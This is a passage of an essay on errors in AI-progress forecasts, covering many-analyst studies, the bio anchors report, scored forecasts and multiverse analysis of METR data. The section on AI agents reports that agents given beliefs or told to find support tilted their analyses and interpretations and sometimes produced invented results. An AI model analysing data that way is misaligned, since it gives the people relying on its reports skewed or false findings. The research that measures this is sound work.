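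Some of the spread may not be error. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since they could choose between measures of immigration and among six areas of social policy, such as housing and pensions. If immigration affects support for housing but not for pensions, two different estimates can both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that careful definitions matter, but said they had wanted to imitate the common situation where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable. AI forecasters are often in that situation, and part of their disagreement about algorithmic progress came from measuring different things.

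The largest of the three experiments, *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), had 164 teams test the same finance hypotheses on the same data. It measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. *Non-Standard Errors*, an earlier version of the paper, found that this range was about as large as the standard errors, so the choice of analyst added about as much uncertainty as sampling did. The participants underestimated how much their results would differ.

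Teams that did better work disagreed less. Menkveld (2022), in *Nonstandard Errors II*, reported that the range of results was 25% narrower when a team's results were one standard deviation easier to reproduce, and 33% narrower when reviewers rated its paper one standard deviation higher. But the range was 26% wider for teams with one standard deviation more top publications. Menkveld's account doesn't discuss prior beliefs.

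Adding rounds of peer feedback cut the range by almost half. The teams may have moved closer to the truth, or only closer to each other. Suppose the error that all teams share is as large as each team's own error, so the correlation between teams' errors is 0.5. If feedback halves each team's own error and leaves the shared error unchanged, the spread falls by half but a typical team's total error falls by only 21%. The correlation rises to 0.8, and the average of many teams is no more accurate than before.

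### The dispute over researchers' beliefs

An analyst's belief can bias a forecast more than it biases any single choice. Suppose a growth estimate depends on ten choices, each with an independent error of about 10%, and an analyst who expects fast progress tends to set each one 5% too high. The independent errors typically combine to about 35%, while the ten 5% biases multiply to 63%. Averaging ten analysts who share that expectation reduces the independent error to about 10% but does not reduce the 63% bias. Including enough analysts with the opposite expectation could offset it.

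Borjas and Breznau reported this kind of pattern when they reanalysed the immigration experiment. Before the analyses began, the organisers had asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. After adjusting for academic discipline, experience and other characteristics, Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration reported more positive effects than teams against it. The gap was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

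Five choices accounted for about two thirds of the gap:

- whether to combine several survey questions into one measure
- whether to measure immigration as the share of foreign-born residents or as yearly net migration
- whether to model differences between combinations of country and year
- whether to include all the available countries
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Borjas and Breznau argued that the original study had missed this because it adjusted for the teams' choices, which hides any effect that beliefs have on results through those choices.

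The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Borjas and Breznau acknowledged. Only nine of the 71 teams counted as anti-immigration, and the gap was small before the adjustments. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argued that the result depended on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that each of these teams was the only one in its category of academic disciplines, so adjusting for discipline left no other team to compare it with. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

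Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that the critique did not require them to change their conclusions. They found an effect in 88% of 883 versions of the analysis, using a lenient 10% significance threshold, while Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of 84. The results could differ so much because each side chose which versions to run. An effect that depends on how an analyst classifies four teams is weak evidence, so this experiment leaves open whether the researchers' beliefs biased their results.

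### Assigning beliefs to AI agents

Researchers can assign beliefs to AI agents through their instructions, which they can't easily do with people. Miao and colleagues did this with the same immigration question, giving some agents a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and could see its earlier results before each new round. It then picked one of the 100 to report.

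The two groups' average reported effects differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams with opposing views. The agents' gap was almost zero in the first round, grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which result to report. For example, two agents found nearly identical negative effects in a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and planned to adjust for them.

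Both responses were defensible, so reviewers had trouble spotting the tilt. Miao and colleagues asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields to check 40 of the reports on this question and three others. A majority of reviewers found no major error in 31 of them. The tilt was easier to see across many analyses. Agents with pro-immigration instructions were more likely to measure immigration by yearly flows, which tended to give positive results, and less likely to use the share of foreign-born residents, which tended to give negative ones.

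In another test, Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The gap between the groups shrank to 0.008, all of it error because the correct answer was now zero.

Miao and colleagues also compared the human teams' results with all the analyses that the agents had tried. If the human results were random draws from that set, about 5% of them would fall among its most extreme 5%. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues took this as a sign of selective reporting. Another possible explanation is that people use some methods that agents don't, which would make ordinary human results look extreme. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried.

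Other experiments found weaker effects of belief. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses across three datasets, using four AI models and five versions of the instructions. The datasets included the soccer data and a METR trial of how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for problems such as invented results. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference.

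Instructions to look for support mattered much more. When Bertran and colleagues strongly encouraged the agents to find support, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from the most strongly encouraged agents, and excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Switching to another AI model also changed the conclusions, especially on the soccer and programming data.

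Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the immigration question 20 times each. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policies changed their choices, but the average estimate for both agents moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. When the researchers instead asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates had changed little, so most of the increase came from how it interpreted them.

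These experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with neutral instructions. Miao's agents also had to choose a single result from 100, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged everything their agents produced. Having to choose one result can't be the whole explanation, because Miao's groups had already diverged before they made that choice. Still, a forecaster who tries several models and publishes one headline date has the same opportunity as Miao's agents to stop at a result that fits an earlier belief.

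### Agreement from shared habits and copying

Analysts can make the same errors without sharing a belief, for example because they learned the same methods or copy each other. AI agents are an extreme case, because many of them can be copies of one model.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents with 20 of the human teams and found that neither agent settled on one standard method. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, while Codex produced 18 and a human team produced 16. But the number of estimates is a poor measure of how independent they are. Two Codex analyses typically shared 70% of the choices that appeared in either one, while two human analyses shared about 45%. Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human ones overall, but half of its runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, compared with only a quarter of the human teams.

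In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) reused the design of the finance experiment with 150 Claude agents. The agents tested six hypotheses using ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund. On the hypothesis about trading volume, agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates of volume.

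When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 OpenAI agents, 34 of them counted shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7 percentage points a year to 1.7. The agents agreed because they had made the same choice, which doesn't show that counting shares is the better measure. Someone who saw only their results would have had little reason to suspect that another reasonable measure gave a result in the opposite direction.

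All 150 Claude agents also estimated change by fitting a straight trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in the original experiment had calculated relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao thought their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, might be partly responsible. Running more of these agents would not have shown how much the results depended on using a trend line.

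Gao and Xiao then gave the agents written reviews from other AI agents. In response, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the changes went in all directions and barely changed the spread. Next, the agents read the five top-rated reports. Where agents converged on one type of measure, the spread within that type fell by 80 to 99%. Much of the convergence was copying. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had persuaded the agents that one measure was better, most of the switches would have gone the same way.

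The human finance teams had gone through similar stages, including seeing the top-rated papers, so some of the near-halving in their disagreement could also have come from copying. People may have learned more from the feedback than the agents did, but we can't tell from the narrower range whether they learned or copied.

### From tests of hypotheses to AI forecasts

The size of the disagreement in these experiments doesn't carry over directly to AI forecasts. The immigration effect was close to zero, so a small change in method could turn a negative result into a positive one. METR's time horizons have grown so much that analysts mostly disagree about how fast they are growing. But the experiments asked about existing data, while a forecast goes beyond the data, where curves that fit the past equally well can reach the same level years apart.

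The findings about shared error probably carry over better, and may even understate the problem. Teams in the experiments did their first analyses separately, whereas AI forecasters read each other's work, discuss drafts and often start from the same METR data. Many also start with strong views about how quickly AI is advancing. If most of them expect fast progress, or most expect slow progress, their choices could all bias their forecasts in the same direction. The mixed results from AI agents make this a plausible risk but don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

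ErnestScribbler, Moss, Ge and colleagues, and Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data to reanalyse its time horizons, and the curves they considered ranged from accelerating growth to a plateau. These reanalyses resemble an informal many-analyst study, but nobody recruited the analysts or gave them a common question. People who suspect a mistake have more reason to start a reanalysis than people who are satisfied with the original, so the results could be more varied than those of recruited teams.

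Seeing METR's trend first could have the opposite effect. In the immigration experiment, every team began by reproducing a published study that had found no effect. Borjas and Breznau thought this might help explain why so many of the later estimates were close to zero. Analysts who begin by reproducing METR's straight line may likewise stay closer to it than they otherwise would.

A more direct test would be to recruit teams with different expectations about AI, record those expectations in advance and ask every team to forecast the same milestone from the same data. The organisers could also include artificial datasets with a known growth rate, as Miao and colleagues did with shuffled data for which the correct answer was zero. If most teams missed the known rate in the same direction, the organisers would have found a shared error without waiting years for the milestone. But artificial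 data could not reveal mistakes in METR's measurements.

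## What past forecasts show about cancellation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most forecasters now expect it sooner. Cotra's high and low guesses about how much computation transformative AI would take roughly offset each other, but her figure for algorithmic progress was far too low, and several smaller errors also made her forecast later. Most other forecasts that can now be checked also predicted progress that was too slow, with some clear exceptions.

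### How Cotra's report reached 2050

Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, first asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". Several started from the computing capacity of the human brain and differed in whether the AI would have to learn from tasks lasting seconds or years. Another started from all the computation animal brains had performed over evolutionary history. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution.

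She then forecast spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress. Multiplying their growth rates gives the growth of effective compute, and with constant rates the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(C_{\text{needed}}/C_{\text{now}})}{\log(g_{\text{spending}} \times g_{\text{price}} \times g_{\text{algorithms}})}$$

Here *C* is the amount of computation, and each *g* is a yearly growth factor.

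Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts Cotra's figure for growth in effective compute at 3.6 times a year. Her forecast had to cover roughly twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train. Covering that distance at 3.6 times a year takes about 22 years.

A constant rate would take twenty-two years from 2020 and end in 2042, somewhat before Cotra's median. She expected growth to slow. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the rates she used from 2025 onwards: spending doubles every 2.5 years, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and the computation needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Together these give growth of 2.1 to 2.5 times a year. Five years at 3.6 times a year followed by these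 slower rates would reach twelve orders of magnitude between 2049 and 2053, close to her median.

### The errors that offset and the errors that added up

Critics attacked the anchors more than any other part of the report, and some of the anchors were strange. But Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain learning from tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result. He couldn't tell whether the anchors cancelled out because the method worked as intended or because of luck.

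This cancellation means only that the extreme anchors were balanced around the middle one, which could still be wrong. At Cotra's growth rate, an error of a factor of ten in the middle anchor would move the date by 1.8 years, so an error of several orders of magnitude would move it considerably.

The growth rates had no such balance. For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved roughly every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test with a clear score, and a general system might need separate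 advances in vision, language and movement. She settled on roughly 30% a year, but later estimates are nearer 200%.

She had acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that she expected many readers to change her assumption.

The table shows how each correction changes the time needed to cross twelve orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's later figures are 3.6 times a year for computation and 3.0 times a year for algorithms. Cotra's figure for computation is worked out from her total.

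| Figures used | Computation per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 years |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 years |
| Only computation corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 years |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 years |

Algorithms account for most of the difference. Even if computation had grown slower than Cotra expected by a factor of 1.3, instead of faster by the same factor, the true wait would have been about 15 years, and her forecast of 22 years would still have been seven years too long. An error of ordinary size in the growth rate of computation could not have cancelled such a large error in the rate of algorithmic progress.

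Several smaller errors made things worse. Cotra left out the lengthening of training runs, which lets a company use more computation without buying more chips. In 2022 she also revised her hardware estimates. By Hadshar's account, she had originally assumed an older chip when a newer one was two to three times as powerful, and rental prices two to three times what large companies paid. She had also assumed that training would use a third of a chip's maximum speed, and developers later reached about half. All three corrections make computation cheaper, by a factor of 6 to 13.5 in total. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only mild evidence of a common cause. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, they amount to a delay of one and a half to two years.

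### The 2025 report card

Alexander took his growth figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's model. Davidson built that model in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's, adding the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. According to Alexander, this addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's version with Epoch AI's numbers gave 2030. Alexander concluded that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations.

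Crox made two changes to a version of Davidson's model that put full automation of the economy in 2040. The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox's figure of 2030 is an average over faster and slower scenarios.

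So in this model the amount of computation needed mattered at least as much as the growth rates. The 2.5% was a rough guess, and Crox considered anything from 1 to 10% possible, so it can't establish that the original requirement was nearly four orders of magnitude too high. But if the requirement was that far off, the balance among Cotra's anchors didn't prevent the error, because they were balanced around the wrong value.

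Two critics had come close to identifying the problem earlier. nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, chiefly the continued fall in the price of computation, and added in passing that the algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had used fixed rates for algorithmic progress and computing prices instead of ranges. Her best-guess inputs gave an 8% chance that enough computation would be available by 2030. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200% a year would have raised that figure.

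### Whether the anchors should have been averaged

When the economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, he raised a different objection, that Cotra had averaged the anchors' probability distributions. The anchors contradict one another, and he thought they were all estimates of the same quantity, the amount of computation the task takes. Someone with several uncertain estimates of one quantity should normally multiply their distributions together and rescale the result.

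Averaging and multiplying the anchors' distributions can give very different results. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10³⁰ operations and another at 10³⁶, each with a bell-shaped uncertainty of two orders of magnitude (one standard deviation). Both methods give a median of 10³³, but averaging leaves a 25% chance that 10³⁰ operations or fewer would be enough, while multiplying leaves less than 2%. The anchors' errors appear to cancel either way, but only multiplying concentrates probability around the midpoint, which is not especially likely under either anchor.

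Readers who defended Cotra against Roodman's review argued that her anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will be like. For example, it might learn from short tasks or need very long ones, but not both. If so, the right procedure is to give each hypothesis a probability and average, as she did. Multiplying would make sense if each anchor were a separate piece of evidence about the same hypothesis.

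The defence is convincing for the anchors that really exclude each other. But at most one of those hypotheses is right and the others add only error, so the balance between them offers only limited reassurance. Roodman's practical advice, to ask what could reconcile such different answers before combining them, holds up better than his mathematics. He ended up preferring a single framework with two levels of learning, one for training an individual system and one for searching over designs, which evolution did in nature.

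### The same model with other people's inputs

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the date depended on Cotra's judgement about growth. The institute had run a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. Some questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar kept Cotra's anchors, replaced the other inputs with the superforecasters' medians and got a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. When Hadshar used the fast and slow ends of the superforecasters' ranges, the dates ran from about 2065 to beyond 2100.

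The inputs didn't all differ in the same direction:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this fell far short of offsetting their pessimism about spending and hardware. The computation in the largest training run grows about a millionfold in 25 years with Cotra's rates for spending and prices, but only about 540-fold with theirs. Hadshar found that the spending rate made the biggest difference.

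The comparison is imperfect because the tournament's questions covered retail chip prices and image classification, while Cotra had allowed for bulk discounts and more general abilities. But the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run was already too low by 2023, a year before the date they were forecasting. The actual price of computation had also fallen below their 90% range. Cotra's price estimate, revised in 2022, was also wrong but closer. Her billion-dollar figure for the largest run in 2025 was still far above the estimated cost of any run so far, so it was too early to tell whose spending forecast would be more accurate.

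When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, they gave transformative AI by 2070 (defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%) a 3.75% chance. Cotra's model gave about 35% with their inputs. They evidently disagreed with more than her growth rates, so the 2090 date shouldn't be taken as their forecast, but it does show how far changing only a model's inputs can move its date.

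### Did the answer shape the inputs?

A reader commenting on Alexander's review suggested that the forecast may have gone wrong because social pressure had largely settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have changed some other input until the date looked respectable again. The reader attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to dishonesty. As evidence, the reader noted that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

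Alexander replied that looking into the case had made him believe this less. Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose a different number. She had adjusted its result toward slower progress, but he thought adjusting it toward faster progress would still have produced a date far too late. The rest of her inputs were more or less right.

The reader replied by pointing to Cotra's own revisions. Her 2022 update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Reasonable versions of the model with earlier dates had therefore existed all along.

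Alexander's point about the adjustment is weaker than it looks. A gain of 30% a year means a halving about every 32 months, twice the 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study. An adjustment of the same size in the other direction would have given eight months, or a gain of 183% a year, almost exactly the later estimate. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years with Alexander's adjustment, 18 with none, and 13 with the opposite one. Even with only one study to work from, the analyst's choice of adjustment could change the result by up to nine years.

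Still, eight months was not a likely choice in 2020. Cotra also had a summary of Grace's 2013 study of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, so none of the evidence she had pointed to a halving time as short as eight months. Her reasons for choosing a longer one were sensible, and she stated them.

Cotra's spending forecast also counts against the reader's suspicion. An analyst who wanted a late date could easily have assumed that a training run in 2025 would cost less than a billion dollars, as the superforecasters later did. Her 2022 revisions were also not all in one direction. She moved her median ten years earlier even though she considered a billion-dollar run by 2025 less likely than before.

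The reader conceded that the suspicion is hard to disprove, and that Cotra's update came before the release of ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more. A record of every version of the model she ran before publication, with the date and reason for each change, could help test the suspicion. It would support the reader's view if inputs had tended to change after early results and stay the same after late ones. The finished report can't show this, because honest and motivated choices can produce the same numbers.

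### Forecasts that people have scored

A single report is a small sample, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off and always underestimated progress, while AI experts were somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have had a fairly accurate forecast.

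Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

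A survey by the AI Digest, which asked 421 people in early 2025 to forecast the end of that year, had more varied results. Most respondents came from the Digest's own followers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed how they did:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
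| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, one was too high and two were clearly too low. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts missed by an average of 10 points in either direction. When overestimates are allowed to offset underestimates, the forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. The errors partly cancelled, but much less than independent errors centred on zero usually would with more questions.

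Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

*AI 2027* missed in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so a change they expected to take a year would take about 18 months. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd later cited a range of 70 to 90%. The scenario described the single course of events they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so a shortfall doesn't by itself mean that their median was wrong.

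Even the grading depended on analysts' choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66% by averaging within categories of prediction first, and 75 to 84% by treating every prediction separately. Their results for time horizons varied even more. Progress was 104% as fast as in a central run of their 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred and most other forecasts predicted slower progress, so an average of the two would often have been more accurate than either. Revenue is the exception, because *AI 2027* was too low as well. It gave the largest AI company a yearly revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The AI Digest's respondents were also far too low, as were the superforecasters, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90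 billion by the end of 2026, when the two had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies may turn out too high, but without a forecast like his, any weighted average would have been too low.

### Why a shared miss doesn't identify its cause

When most forecasters miss in the same direction, their errors are correlated. It is tempting to blame a choice they all made, but an event that none of them could have foreseen has the same effect. The error of forecaster *i* can be written as

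$$\text{forecast}_i - \text{outcome} = c + e_i - u$$

Here *c* is the effect of choices that all the forecasters share, $e_i$ is the effect of forecaster *i*'s own choices, and *u* is the effect of an unforeseen event. Averaging many forecasts removes most of $e_i$ and leaves *c* − *u*. If the average forecast is two doublings too low, the shared choices may have been two doublings too cautious, with no unforeseen event. The same error would result if the shared choices were exactly right and an event added two doublings, or if they were one doubling too bold and an event added three.

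The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey were probably too low both because respondents were given an outdated figure and because they underestimated growth. The survey gave respondents a combined revenue rate of $4.7 billion for the companies, but OpenAI's part of that figure was from August 2024, and by the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure makes the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36. Underestimated growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4, since the median forecast implied a 3.4-fold rise from the figure supplied and revenue rose 4.8-fold from the correct one. So roughly half of the miss, on a logarithmic scale, may have come from a number that every respondent was given. Epoch AI also thought the outdated figure could explain only part of the miss.

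To tell the two causes apart, an analyst can go back to the information available on the day of the forecast and try other defensible choices. If one of them would have come close, choice was at least part of the problem. This was true of Todd's forecasts. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster rate was already in the data, and using it would have made his forecasts more accurate. He had also misjudged steady growth on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both habits in late 2025.

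Even so, the choice was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If the speedup had come from a one-time gain and faded, the halfway forecasts would have overestimated progress, and forecasts that fully adopted the new trend would have overestimated it by more. The slower choice was wrong partly because developers kept finding ways to improve reasoning models, whose rise Epoch AI links to the acceleration.

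The boom that followed ChatGPT in late 2022 is the obvious candidate for an event that Cotra's report did not foresee. One reader of Alexander's review argued that the boom had changed investment, and therefore timelines, more than he allowed. Alexander answered that Cotra had predicted investment well. Another reader thought the money might also have sped up algorithmic progress by attracting more researchers. But in December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, Epoch AI published an estimate from historical data that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, a gain of about 150% a year. Algorithms had apparently been improving much faster than Cotra assumed before the boom could have affected them. Much of her largest error therefore came from misjudging past progress, which nobody had yet measured well, and she increased the error by adjusting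 the estimate from the one good study in the wrong direction.

The number of forecasts that missed is also weaker evidence than it seems of how common such errors are. Todd's benchmarks, time horizons and revenue figures all cover the same 18 months and mostly the same few companies' models. If those models improve unexpectedly fast, nearly every forecast about them will be too low. Ten such misses are much closer to one surprise than to ten separate ones, and a single slow year could make many of the same forecasters' next predictions too high.

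## Averaging over many defensible analyses

An analyst can run every defensible analysis and average the results, rather than rely on errors to cancel by chance. This reduces the influence of any single arbitrary choice, but the average still depends on which analyses the analyst thinks to include and how they are weighted. For example, three curves fit METR's time horizons about equally well, and two sensible ways of weighting them give dates five months apart for the same milestone.

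### Listing the choices and running them all

Steegen et al. (2016) named this approach multiverse analysis and demonstrated it on a published study of 275 women. The original researchers had found that single women were less religious at the fertile stage of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

Steegen et al. first listed the choices in preparing the data and the reasonable alternatives for each, which mostly came from the same researchers' other papers. There were five ways to decide which days count as fertile, two ways to predict the next period, three ways to classify relationships, three rules about cycle length and two about how sure women had to be of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations.

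Sixty combinations were inconsistent, such as those that excluded women based on their reported cycle length but dated their cycles using a different, calculated length. Removing these combinations left 120, of which only seven gave a statistically significant result, so the published finding depended on an unusual combination.

The last step is to find out which choices matter most. In a second study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result for religiosity, and significance depended a lot on how the analyst classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". A clearer survey question would have removed that choice and cut the first study's combinations from 120 to 40.

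Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a similar method that sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. They remove redundant options. For example, including both a version that adds 1 to a number before taking its logarithm and a version that adds 1.1 would count one idea twice. They tested a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and only 37 specifications supported the claim with a significant result.

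The last step of their method tests all the specifications together. The analyst shuffles the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link, and reruns every specification. Repeating this many times shows what chance alone produces. A forecaster could adapt this to test whether growth has sped up, but not to test a forecast date, because no date corresponds to "no effect".

### A multiverse for one-month AI

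The same steps work for a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. A reasonable menu might have six choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All, or only the private ones | 2 |
| Success curve | Separate steepness for each AI model, one shared steepness, or Nguyen and Fithian's shared spline | 3 |
| Human times | As recorded, capped at eight hours, or corrected for noise | 3 |
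| AI models | Record-setters, or all main numbered releases | 2 |
| Start of the trend | 2019, 2023 or 2024 | 3 |
| Shape of the trend | Straight line, line with a bend in early 2024, power law or quadratic | 4 |

These make 432 combinations, but some don't work. Thirty-six combine a trend that starts in 2024 with a bend in early 2024, which can't be estimated without earlier data. Another 44 use the spline and count every long task as eight hours. The spline's shape comes entirely from the data, and these combinations have no data for the longer horizons of the best models. For the remaining 352, the analyst would need 16 sets of time horizons and would fit 22 trends to each.

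Published figures are enough for a smaller version. METR's audit of its scoring, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leads to eight possible horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. Combining these with the three doubling times from METR's revised tasks gives 24 specifications. Their dates for one-month AI range from January 2027 to October 2028, with a median of September 2027. The next table shows how far each choice moves the average date.

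| Choice | Effect on the average date |
|---|---|
| Start of the trend (2019 or 2024) | 16 months |
| All tasks or only private ones | 2.6 months |
| With or without noise correction | 1.4 months |
| Separate or shared steepness | 0.8 months |

Like the earlier dates based on Opus 4.6, these are only illustrations.

The scoring choices don't cancel out here. METR's standard options give the earliest date for every starting year because every alternative considered here lowers the horizon. For the trend since 2023, the standard options give June 2027, while the median of all eight horizons gives September. But counting people's failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would raise the horizons and make this trend's dates about two months earlier, so the apparent bias depends partly on whether the analyst thinks of that option.

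### How the menu affects the average

An analyst chooses the specifications in a multiverse, so they aren't a random sample of all possible analyses. Another analyst might choose a different set and get a different average.

Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon are a simple example. The straight line gives July 2032, the power law June 2030 and the quadratic December 2029. Weighting them equally gives an average of about December 2030. But the power law and the quadratic both describe accelerating growth. An analyst who sees the main question as whether growth is steady or accelerating might give each answer half the weight, which moves the average to about May 2031. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss also considered someone who believes in acceleration and splits the weight between the power law and the quadratic, which would give an average of March 2030.

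Moss included a fourth curve, which levels off, "because, well, why not?" It almost never reaches the milestone, so with it included the average date is no longer meaningful. The median still exists, but it moves from June 2030 to about the middle of 2031.

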